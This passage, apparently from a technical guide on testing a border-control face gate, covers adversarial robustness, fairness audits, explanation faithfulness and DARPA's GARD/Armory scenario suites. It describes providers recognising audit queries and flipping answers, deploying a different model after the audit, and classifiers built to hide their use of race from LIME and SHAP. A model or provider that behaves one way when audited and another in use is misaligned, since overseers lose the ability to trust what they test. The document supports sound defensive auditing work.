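For impersonation, the average over groups can be misleading because the impostor chooses whose passport to use. If an attack works 60% of the time with passports from a group that makes up 5% of travellers, and 2% of the time with everyone else's, the overall success rate is 4.9% and the gate passes a limit of 5%. But an impostor who knows about the weakness will buy a passport from the vulnerable group and have a 60% chance of getting through. The security requirement should therefore apply to the group with the highest success rate, even if the owner has no interest in fairness.

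Unlike an ordinary error rate, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, so the measured gap between two groups may be larger or smaller than the true gap. If testers developed their attack mostly on photographs of one group, it may be weak against the other. They could report a two-point gap, from 80% to 78%, and miss an attack that would reduce the second figure to 50%. They should tune the attack separately for each group and repeat the checks for a faulty attack within each group. Training a model to resist attacks can also widen the gap between groups, which is a reason to repeat the comparison after every defence the supplier adds.

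### Models that pass the audit and behave differently in use

A model's provider may also be the attacker. An outside auditor often can't inspect the model and has to rely on the answers the provider returns. In the kind of audit that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies, the auditor sends a set of inputs and estimates the demographic parity gap by subtracting the share of positive answers in one group from the share in the other. A provider who recognises the auditor's queries can change some answers before returning them.

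It doesn't have to change many, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's rate by 1/n, so cheating is cheapest in the smaller group. To bring a gap of d down to a limit of τ, the provider has to flip about

m = (d − τ) × size of the smaller group

The search model has a gap of 30 points. If the limit is 10 points and the auditor sends 500 cases from each group, the provider needs to flip 100 of the 1,000 answers to pass. If the auditor sends 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, 20 flips in group B are enough. An audit set that mirrors a population with a small minority is therefore easier to cheat on than a balanced one.

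The auditor can spot-check, for example by having ordinary customers submit some of the same inputs and comparing the answers. If a check on a flipped answer exposes it with probability q, then k checks on an audit of n answers detect the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

If a check always exposes a flipped answer (q = 1), 50 checks have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one in the balanced audit but only a 64% chance in the unbalanced one, which would need about 150 checks to reach 95%. If a check exposes a flipped answer only half the time, the chance for 50 checks on the unbalanced audit falls to 39%. Balancing the groups is an easy precaution. Hiding which group each input belongs to also helps, because the provider needs that information to choose the most useful answers to flip.

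A provider can also answer honestly during the audit and switch models afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that deploys a model that agrees with the audited one only on the inspected samples. No finite set of samples can rule this out. The paper derives lower bounds on how much manipulation can go undetected, which depend on the number of samples, the imbalance between the groups and the tolerance in the fairness limit. More samples and a tighter tolerance reduce the possible manipulation but do not eliminate it.

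The border agency is in a stronger position than an outside auditor because it is the customer. It can insist on receiving the model itself, test that copy, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. If the fingerprint on each gate matches, the gate is running the model that the agency tested. The threshold and the camera software can also change the error rates, so the fingerprint has to cover them too. The agency has to rerun the group comparisons after each update from the supplier.

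## Explainability requirements: what an explanation must do and how to test it

The officer at the desk may have a minute to decide whether to overrule the gate's rejection of a traveller, and would like to know whether the low similarity score came from glare on the traveller's glasses or from a different face. Comparing error rates between groups doesn't explain an individual rejection. An auditor looking for a forbidden factor, such as skin colour, needs to know what affects decisions across thousands of travellers. A traveller who contests a rejection needs to know what would have changed the result, such as a newer passport photograph.

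*Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020) says that one system may need several explanations, each tailored to a group of users. Its most basic principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for every decision, but it notes that this alone doesn't require the evidence to be correct or even to make sense. An incorrect or nonsensical explanation could therefore satisfy a contract that requires only "an explanation".

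### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

The officer and the traveller need a local explanation, which covers one decision. The auditor needs a global explanation of how the model behaves in general.

Some models are readable by design. The model that picks travellers for baggage searches could be a points table with five entries, which an officer could add up by hand. The table is also the explanation, so nobody has to check that the explanation matches the model. A face-matching network has millions of parameters with no individual meaning, so any explanation has to come from a separate method that developers apply after training. Such a "post hoc" explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its decision, even when the decision is correct.

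Most post hoc methods are feature attributions, which score each input by how much it mattered. For photographs, the usual display is a saliency map, which highlights the highest-scoring pixels.

### Shapley values with two features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. It is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a model predicts how likely the gate is to reject a genuine traveller from two features, the age of the passport photograph and the lighting (the numbers are invented):

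| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph | 2% | 10% |
| Old photograph | 6% | 30% |

A traveller with an old photograph in poor light has a 30% chance of rejection, 28 points above the best case. To divide those 28 points, the method starts from the best case and changes one feature at a time, in both possible orders:

- Photograph first: the old photograph adds 4 points (2% to 6%), and then poor light adds 24 (6% to 30%).
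- Light first: poor light adds 8 points (2% to 10%), and then the old photograph adds 20 (10% to 30%).

The Shapley value is the average over the orders, which is 12 points for the photograph and 16 for the light. The values always add up to the total difference. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the averages.

The values depend on what the method compares the traveller with. If the comparison is someone who also has an old photograph but stands in good light, the photograph's value falls to 0 and the light's rises to 24, although the model and the decision are the same. SHAP software normally takes its comparisons from a background dataset, which the specification should name. The specification should also define "Shapley value", because there is more than one way to calculate it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and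 Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes calculating Shapley values by retraining the model without each feature, whereas SHAP keeps the same model and replaces the feature's value. The results can differ because a retrained model may rely on a similar feature in place of the missing one.

Shapley values also don't predict what a change would achieve. The photograph's value is 12, but a new photograph would cut this traveller's risk by 20 points. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of SHAP or a related method, Integrated Gradients, can't be sure of predicting whether raising an input would raise the output any better than by guessing. Two models can have identical attributions and behave in opposite ways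 close to the input in question. This is a worst-case result, and attributions may still be informative about a particular model, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. It recommends deciding exactly what question to answer and then querying the model directly. The agency can answer the traveller by taking a new photograph and running the comparison again.

### Faithfulness

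An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. The usual check is the deletion test:

1. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 1% with a neutral fill and run the model again.
3. Continue until no original pixels are left.
4. Average the model's score for its original answer over all the steps.

A low average means the score fell quickly, so the highlighted pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from the fill and adds pixels back, so a high average is better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) gives a reasonably complete specification, with 100 steps and the average colour of the training images as the fill.

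Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with several fills, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. They proved that this happens even for linear models. For example, a model might compute 3a + b for an input with a = 1 and b = 10. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 10, so b looks more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score three times as much for a, which makes a look more important.

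Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the model had trained on. Picard and colleagues found that the existing fills either left information in the image or produced such unnatural images. The score may therefore fall only because the image looks unnatural. The test can also miss a feature that matters, because if two parts of a face carry the same information, deleting one may not change the score. Testers should at least use two different fills and compare the results with those from deleting pixels in random order.

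Face matching allows a better test, because testers can alter a face and so know which region the explanation should highlight. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, digitally altered one feature of a face, such as the nose or eyebrows, to make a slightly different person. The explanation method then had to highlight the region that distinguished the real match from the altered one. Their benchmark has 3,648 such cases from 95 people. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) uses a test closer to the gate's problem. It pastes patches of an impostor's face onto a genuine photograph until the model rejects the pair, then checks whether the explanation finds the patches. A method that passes can locate an artificial cause of rejection, but ageing or a bad camera angle affects the whole face and may be harder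 to locate.

### Explanations that ignore the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has almost nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could fit only by memorising them.

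Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same maps for a randomised network as for a trained one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken it for a real explanation, but its positive and negative values had almost no correlation with those in the original map.

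This check can rule a method out, but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the parameters. The result can also depend on how testers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, so the method seemed to fail. But the tenths of the image that the maps ranked most important overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather predictions, repeats the randomisation with five seeds and compares the randomised models' explanations with one another as a control.

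Recent work has found the same weakness in methods for explaining whole language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends also running every explanation method on a randomised network, and trusting only findings that are clearly stronger than those from the randomised network.

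Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a language model's internal signals into features that people can name, often fail comparisons with random baselines. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar interpretability scores for trained and random language models in many settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values lowered its interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, though they reproduced the signals fairly well. A supplier's high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence unless the supplier also reports the score for a random baseline.

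### Stability

A stable explanation changes little when the input changes slightly and the decision stays the same. Testers can measure stability by ranking the pixels by importance before and after the change, then calculating the correlation between the two rankings or the overlap between the most important pixels in each.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the explanations of 512 correctly classified photographs. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, they could change the saliency map drastically without changing the label, in one case moving the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Random noise of the same size reduced the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels in the original and new maps to below 30%, but hardly changed the maps' overall shape. For an officer who sees a highlighted region, the shift in its centre is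 therefore a better measure of change than pixel overlap.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation method may not be at fault when an explanation is unstable. If a tiny change to the input alters what the network responds to, a faithful explanation has to change too. A method can also easily be stable without being faithful, for example by always highlighting the nose.

Retraining can change explanations as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete. If two features are equally informative, retraining with a different random seed reverses their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging attributions over 25 or more models reduces reversals to below 1%, but the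 ranking then has to include ties.

This matters less for explaining a single rejection, because the gate runs one fixed model and a faithful explanation of that model is still correct. But an auditor who ranks features to find a stand-in for race could reach a different conclusion after the supplier's next update.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

The model's owner may also try to deceive the auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that rated COMPAS defendants as high-risk if they were Black and low-risk otherwise, then hid its use of race from SHAP and from LIME, another common attribution method. Both methods make altered copies of a record, run the model on them, and fit a simple model to the results. The copies often differ from real records, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. Their classifier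 used race for real defendants and an irrelevant feature for the copies.

With LIME, the irrelevant feature replaced race as the top feature for every defendant in the test set. With SHAP, the attack displaced race for 84% of them. On real defendants, the classifier built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly racist one in all cases, and the one built to fool SHAP did so in 91%.

An auditor who compared decisions on real records would have noticed, since nearly every Black defendant was high-risk and nearly everyone else low-risk. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that such "fairwashing" is possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model. Attributions can help an auditor decide where to look, but auditors should use group comparisons and direct tests to search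 for a forbidden factor. For the gate, testers could alter only the skin tone in both photographs of a pair and check that the similarity score stays the same. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this metamorphic testing. It suits the gate better than a saliency map, which can highlight a cheek but can't show whether its colour or its shape affected the score.

### Usefulness to people

Researchers seldom test the separate question of whether an explanation helps its user. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability, of which 128 (0.7%) included a study with people. That share is very low, although the keyword search may have missed some papers and not every paper needs such a study.

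Results are mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies of face matching with AI advice, and people with the advice did not beat the AI alone in any of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain on visual reasoning tasks came from seeing the AI's answer, and the further kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other. However, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations helped people without medical training judge radiology reports more accurately. An explanation may help more when it supplies knowledge the reader lacks than when it highlights part of a face the officer can already see.

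Explanations can also make a wrong decision more persuasive. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a model that misjudged a pair of photographs but gave a specific, coherent justification based on visible details. The paper suggests that such an explanation could help an operator find the error. It could also convince the operator that there is no error, so the agency needs to test the explanations on officers.

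A trial should compare officers who see only the gate's decision with officers who also see the explanation. It should include many more impostors than a normal day, when impostors are so rare that an officer who let everyone through would almost always be right.

The trial also has to report wrongly refused travellers and wrongly admitted impostors separately. Suppose officers judge 100 genuine travellers and 100 impostors whom the gate has rejected. Without explanations, they admit 80 of the genuine travellers and 10 of the impostors. With explanations, they admit 95 and 20. Their accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%, but twice as many impostors get in.

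### A requirement for the gate

A requirement such as "The gate shall provide clear and meaningful explanations of its decisions" is too vague to test. A supplier could display "similarity too low" after every rejection and claim to comply.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, asks for at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness or stability of each kind, and the method's known failure modes. The agency can turn these into limits and add a trial with officers. The numbers here are illustrative:

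| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User and purpose | An officer deciding within one minute whether to admit a traveller whom the gate has rejected |
| Content | A map of the facial regions that lowered the similarity score, with a warning for glare or blur |
| Faithfulness | In 1,000 pairs with one planted change, the map's top region is the changed one at least 80% of the time. Masking that region in both photographs raises the score more than masking a random region of equal size in at least 90% of pairs, with each of two fills |
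| Dependence on the model | After full randomisation with five seeds, the top 10% of pixels overlap with the original map by at most 15% on average |
| Stability | When a second photograph taken moments later gives the same decision, the top region is the same in at least 90% of cases |
| Usefulness | Compared with showing the decision alone, the map raises the share of genuine travellers admitted by at least 10 points and the share of impostors admitted by no more than 1 point |

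If the map passes every test except the last, the agency should leave it off the officer's screen, though it may still help the supplier's engineers locate faults. For travellers who contest a rejection, the agency needs a different requirement, such as a second comparison with a new photograph and a written record of both results.

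## Scenario-based suites and comparison across operating environments

A border agency may want to use the same gate in an airport hall, an outdoor car lane and a ferry terminal that works mostly at night. The model that does best in the hall may do worst at the ferry terminal. The attacker's options also differ, since officers may watch a quiet terminal less closely than a busy hall. The agency therefore needs several tests, each with its own images, attacker and measures. A test that specifies all three is a scenario, and a suite is a set of scenarios that run on shared software.

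### Why GARD used scenarios

One of the best-documented suites came from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA criticised researchers for often measuring robustness in simple ways that had little to do with security. Adversarial training, for example, protects mainly against perturbations measured by the norm used in training. Most studies also covered only still images altered after capture, and many assumed an attacker with unlimited time and computing power. A single score from such a test does not show how a model would handle a sticker on a road sign or a doctored recording.

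DARPA had a government evaluator write scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on attack and defence. Each of the three phases had to include at least one test in the physical world. The scenarios could also set different priorities, such as penalising slow defences or treating one kind of error as worse than another.

DARPA still wanted numbers, so it defined two scores to calculate within each scenario. The scores use four accuracies: N with no attack or defence, P under attack with no defence, B under attack with a standard defence, and M under attack with the new defence.

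DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) divides that recovery by the standard defence's recovery. DARPA considered DIBD the better score for comparing results across scenarios, because it allows for some scenarios being harder to defend than others. By the final phase, it wanted a DFOM above 0.95 everywhere, and a DIBD above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video.

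A DIBD target can be impossible to meet, as results from Armory, the software testbed built for GARD, show. In one scenario in Armory's *Scenarios*, a model classifies overhead photographs by what they show. It is right 93% of the time on clean images and 6% of the time when the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raises that 6% to 40%. With JPEG as the standard defence, even a new defence that restored all the lost accuracy would have a DIBD of only 87/34, or about 2.6, below the target of 3.

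When the attacker uses a patch instead, JPEG lowers accuracy from 23% to 21%. A new defence that raised accuracy from 23% to 60% would have a DIBD of 37/(−2), or −18.5, even though it works well. DARPA had stronger standard defences in mind, but the ratio is unreliable whenever the standard defence has almost no effect. Reports should therefore give all four accuracies along with the ratios.

### An Armory scenario, field by field

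Armory runs each test from a configuration file, so another team can repeat it or swap in a different attack or defence. Its speech-recognition scenario has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn speech into text, with a human operator monitoring passively or not at all |
| Dataset | LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud |
| Baseline model | DeepSpeech 2, already trained |
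| Attacker's objective | Cause any wrong transcript, or cause one chosen transcript |
| Attacker's operating environment | The attacker alters the recording in advance, and it reaches the model through a perfect channel or one with echoes |
| Capabilities | The signal-to-noise ratio must stay above 20 decibels |
| Metrics | Word error rate and signal-to-noise ratio |
| Baseline attacks | PGD, Kenansville and Imperceptible ASR |
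| Baseline defence | MP3 compression |

Developers can compare their own work with the baseline model, attacks and defence. They can also check their setup by reproducing the published baseline results, since a team that can't do so has probably made a mistake.

Some of Armory's fields are too vague to make a test repeatable. The overhead-photograph scenario allows any pattern that a person wouldn't notice at a quick glance, and leaves its maximum size to the testers' judgement. Two honest teams could choose different limits and get very different accuracies. The scenario's limit on patches is more precise, at 25% of the image.

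### The attacker's conditions and the conditions of use

"Operating environment" usually means the conditions in which people will use a model, such as lighting, camera and distance from the subject. Armory's field of that name mostly covers whether the attacker works in advance or live, whether they alter a file or a physical object, and how much they know about the model.

The speech scenario puts the attacker's conditions and the conditions of use in that one field. The attacker prepares the recording in advance, while echoes come from the room and affect honest speakers too. A specification should separate the two, because the owner can often change the conditions of use but can only estimate the attacker's. At the ferry terminal, for example, the agency can install better lamps but can't stop somebody from practising at home with a similar model.

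Separate fields also make it easier to see which combinations the testers left out. If they tested impostors in printed spectacles only under the airport's lamps, and tested only honest travellers at the ferry terminal, they have covered both places and both kinds of traveller but have not tested an impostor at the ferry terminal.

### Results for speech

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the original speech with the power of the attacker's change:

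SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / change power)

At 20 decibels (dB), the change has 1% of the speech's power, and at 40 dB it has 0.01%. A higher number therefore means a smaller budget, the reverse of ε. The word error rate is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 1 if the model adds many words.

The table gives the word error rates from Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*. The Kenansville attack removes faint components of the speech and, unlike the PGD attacks, doesn't use gradients. The PGD attacks "with echoes" are designed to work through more than one acoustic channel.

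| Attack | No defence: clean | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB | With MP3: clean | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville, any error | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| PGD, any error | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| PGD, chosen phrase | 0.11 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| PGD with echoes, any error | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.38 | – | – | – | – |
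| PGD with echoes, chosen phrase | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |

The MP3 defence made the model worse in most of these tests. The Kenansville attack at 20 dB raised the word error rate from 0.10 to 0.27 without the defence, and from 0.13 to 0.36 with it. If accuracy is one minus the word error rate, the defence has a DFOM of about −0.5.

The "any error" rows for PGD also understate the danger. A recording that makes the model output a randomly chosen phrase also produces a wrong transcript, so an attacker who wants any error can use it. At 20 dB, this makes the worst known word error rate about 1.03, not 0.46. The original PGD result barely changed between 30 dB and 20 dB, although the attacker had ten times as much power at 20 dB, which is a sign of a weak attack.

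Armory lists a third attack, Imperceptible ASR, whose word error rate falls from 0.63 after 100 rounds to 0.20 after 200 and 0.11 after 400. It would be odd for an attack to do less damage the longer it runs, so the rate here probably measures the distance from the attacker's chosen phrase, and a low number means success. A reader who assumed that every row used the same measure would conclude instead that the attack weakens with more rounds.

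Later tests added an attacker who wants to reverse a sentence's meaning, such as by changing "he is a good person" to "he is a bad person". At 40 dB, the MP3 defence reduced the share of transcripts that contradicted the original sentence from 53% to 34%. At 20 dB it made little difference, reducing the share from 98% to 96%. Changing one word in five adds only 0.2 to the word error rate, so an owner who checked only that measure could miss these attacks. The same defence can therefore look useful or harmful depending on the attacker's objective, and an average over both objectives would hide this.

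### Budgets that have no common unit

Armory's scenarios also cover driving scenes from CARLA, an open-source simulator, and satellite data that combine radar with optical images. For printed patches, it uses APRICOT, a set of photographs from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The limits on the attacker differ in kind:

| Environment | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital overhead photographs | The image file | A pattern hard to notice at a glance, or a patch of up to 25% of the image |
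| Simulated streets | The surface of a panel in the scene, and in some tests its measured distance | The panel's size and shape |
| Printed patches | A card in a real place | 10 inches across, usually about 2% of the photograph |
| Speech | The recording | SNR above 20 dB |
| Radar and optical images | One of the two sensors' data | A patch of less than 15% of the image |

Decibels cannot be converted to patch area, so there is no way to tell whether a model that withstands 20 dB is more robust than one that withstands a 15% patch. Comparisons make sense only between models in the same row.

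In the radar and optical scenario, the model sorts places into 17 climate zones. It was right on 58.3% of 1,000 clean images, or 55.6% with JPEG compression as a defence. Patches of 5%, 10% and 15% on either sensor reduced its accuracy to zero, with or without the defence, so having a second, unaltered sensor didn't help. These results show that the model is weak, but they can't be used to rank models that all score zero. A tester would have to try smaller patches until some models scored above zero.

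For the simulated scenes, the software draws the patch onto a green panel and adjusts it to match the scene's lighting. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The table shows the test results in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* before and after each attack.

| View and sensors | Attack | mAP | Objects missed | False detections per image | mAP with JPEG |
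|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour | Robust DPatch | 0.79 → 0.72 | 16% → 32% | 4.1 → 4.8 | 0.74 → 0.64 |
| Street, colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.79 → 0.38 | 16% → 40% | 4.1 → 42.6 | – |
| Street, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 → 0.81 | 3% → 13% | 1.0 → 4.8 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Street, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 → 0.50 | 3% → 21% | 1.0 → 22.6 | 0.89 → 0.57 |
| Overhead, colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.60 → 0.04 | 42% → 81% | 3.6 → 54.1 | – |
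| Overhead, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.58 → 0.19 | 39% → 72% | 0.8 → 15.8 | – |

Testing with Robust DPatch alone would have made the street detectors look fairly safe. Adversarial Patch, which can calculate gradients through the step that draws the patch into the scene, did far more damage. Much of that damage was false detections, which might make a car brake unnecessarily. An owner worried mainly about missed pedestrians should look at the missed objects before the mAP.

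The depth sensor's apparent value also depended on what the attacker could change. In an earlier version of the scenario, the attacker could alter only the colours, and mAP fell by at most 0.04. Armory later let the attacker alter the depth readings too. The test images and attacks also changed between versions, so access to the depth readings may not explain the whole difference. The street results come from 20 images and the overhead results from 15, which is enough to show a collapse in performance but too few to distinguish between two similar models.

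### Choosing a model for several environments

Suppose the border agency tests three models at its three sites and records how often each gives the right answer under attack. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Airport hall | Car lane | Ferry terminal | Simple average | Weighted by traffic | Worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75.0% | **90.5%** | 50% |
| B | 85% | 78% | 68% | **77.0%** | 83.1% | 68% |
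| C | 74% | 73% | 72% | 73.0% | 73.8% | **72%** |

The traffic weights are 80% for the hall, 15% for the lane and 5% for the ferry. The winner is different for each way of summarising the results.

A simple average of the three sites is hard to defend because it weights them by how the agency divided its tests, not by their importance. If the agency split the hall into two tests, the hall would count double and Model A would win.

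Weighting sites by traffic makes sense for errors that affect honest travellers, since each traveller counts once. But impostors can choose their site as well as whose passport to use, so one who knows that Model A fails half the time at the ferry terminal can go there. For deliberate attacks, the agency should normally look at the worst site that an attacker can reach.

A worst-case comparison can depend entirely on one badly designed scenario. If the ferry test allows an attack that is impossible in that setting, the agency will buy Model C and lose 21 points in the hall for nothing. Before acting on the result, the agency should check the limits that the deciding scenario sets on the attacker.

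With the full table, the agency can choose site by site, which no summary allows. It could use Model A at the airport and car lane and Model C at the ferry, or buy only Model A and have officers handle the ferry. It can also test how much the weights matter. With the car lane fixed at 15% of traffic, Model A stays ahead of Model B until the ferry carries about 31%, so a small error in the traffic figures wouldn't change the choice.

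Averaging a word error rate with an mAP gives a meaningless number because the two are in different units. Before combining them, the agency would have to convert each into a measure of harm, such as the number of impostors admitted. DARPA's DIBD was an attempt at a common scale, but it measures how much better a defence is than a standard one, not how safe the model is.

### Weather, sensors and sites

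Models also fail without an attack when their inputs no longer resemble their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather. Other causes include slow changes in a landscape, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software. The shift can be sudden, as when a model is used at a new site, or gradual, as when a camera gets dirtier every week.

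GARD excluded general robustness to noise on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance, so the two problems need different work. That made sense for a research programme, but the owner of a gate needs to test against both attacks and noise.

The measures differ as well. Weather isn't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so an average over realistic conditions is often suitable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) averages a model's error over several severities of the same corruption, such as blur or snow, and also reports that average minus the error on clean images. Suppose one model has a 2% error in clear air and 4%, 8% and 15% in light, medium and heavy fog. Another has 8% in clear air and 9%, 10% and 11% in fog. The first has the lower average error in fog, 9% against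 10%, but its average is seven points above its clear-air error, while the second's is only two points above. At a site with frequent heavy fog, the second would be the better choice because its error in those conditions is 11% rather than 15%.

Guo and colleagues propose 23 measures, and found that some defences with high accuracy under attack did badly on other measures. Few owners need all 23, but their advice to test with natural corruptions and more than one norm is more widely useful.

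An attacker can also wait for bad conditions. Suppose the gate accepts 0.1% of undisguised impostors in low evening sun, 2% of disguised ones in normal light and 12% of disguised ones in low sun. Separate tests of sun and disguise would find the first two rates and miss the third. Testers can't run every attack in every kind of weather, but they should at least repeat the strongest attack in the worst natural conditions an attacker could choose.

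### From simulation to the field

A simulator can repeat exactly the same sun, camera angle and distance for every model, which no outdoor test can do. *PADetBench* (2024), another benchmark built on CARLA, notes that physical attacks have moved from flat patches to three-dimensional objects, which makes fair comparison still harder. This repeatability is worth much less if a patch that works in the simulator fails on a real street, or vice versa.

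In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested this for patches that make a detector see an object that isn't there. They designed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors see one of ten things, such as an apple or a person. They first pasted the patches into digital images, then printed the patches, and 20 volunteers photographed them in public places, taking 1,011 photographs in varied light and from varied distances and angles. The table shows how often a patch fooled the detector it was designed for, with the digital result first. Small patches cover less than 10% of the image.

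| Detector | Any false object | The chosen object | Any false object, small patches | The chosen object, small patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% → 43% | 50% → 17% | 80% → 41% | 7% → 15% |
| SSD | 70% → 20% | 23% → 6% | 53% → 14% | 3% → 1% |
| RetinaNet | 78% → 29% | 39% → 3% | 61% → 27% | 5% → 1% |

The printed patches did much worse overall, partly because they were smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the image, while the digital patches covered 5–25%. Among small patches, most of the gap for the chosen object disappears, and the printed patches did better than the digital ones against Faster R-CNN. The gap for any false object remains large. But even among small patches, the printed ones were probably smaller than the digital ones, so the experiment can't show exactly how much printing and photography weaken an attack.

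The ranking of the detectors changed less between the digital and printed tests than the attack success rates did. In both tests, Faster R-CNN was the easiest to fool into detecting any false object, and SSD was the hardest. When the attack had to produce a chosen object, SSD and RetinaNet swapped ranks between the two tests. A simulation may therefore be good enough to choose between two models that differ greatly in robustness, even when its estimates of attack success rates are far off.

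Other studies suggest that simple simulations exaggerate the threat from patches. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, placed printed patches in desert scenes and found that making them work from above was far harder than in earlier experiments. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, drew patches onto traffic signs in real photographs, adjusting for each sign's angle and lighting. Success in simpler digital tests did not predict success under these more realistic conditions.

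Real attackers might do better than these results suggest. APRICOT's patches are fixed, so they can't be adapted to a new model, and a supplier could do well on the dataset simply by using a detector the patches weren't designed for. Armory has a variant with green panels in real photographs, so testers can compute a new patch for each model and draw it onto the panels. Against Faster R-CNN, one attack of this kind got the chosen object detected 99% of the time and another 56%, compared with 17% for the printed patches. A real patch would probably succeed less than 99% of the time, but a determined attacker could probably do better than 17%.

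The National Academies committee concluded that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. It also thought that attacks requiring free access to the model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. However, it acknowledged that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on another.

The agency can measure the difference itself for the gate. It could pick 30 spectacle designs that range from useless to highly effective in simulation, print them all, and photograph volunteers wearing them at each site. If the designs that did best in simulation also do best at the gate, the agency can use the simulator to screen new models and reserve physical tests for the finalists. Printing only the best design would give a single success rate, which isn't enough to check whether the simulator ranks attacks correctly.

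### The tools after GARD

DARPA (2021) publicly released Armory, ART and APRICOT, along with a set of deliberately broken defences for researchers to practise on. By early 2024 GARD was ending, and the agency had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's artificial-intelligence office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

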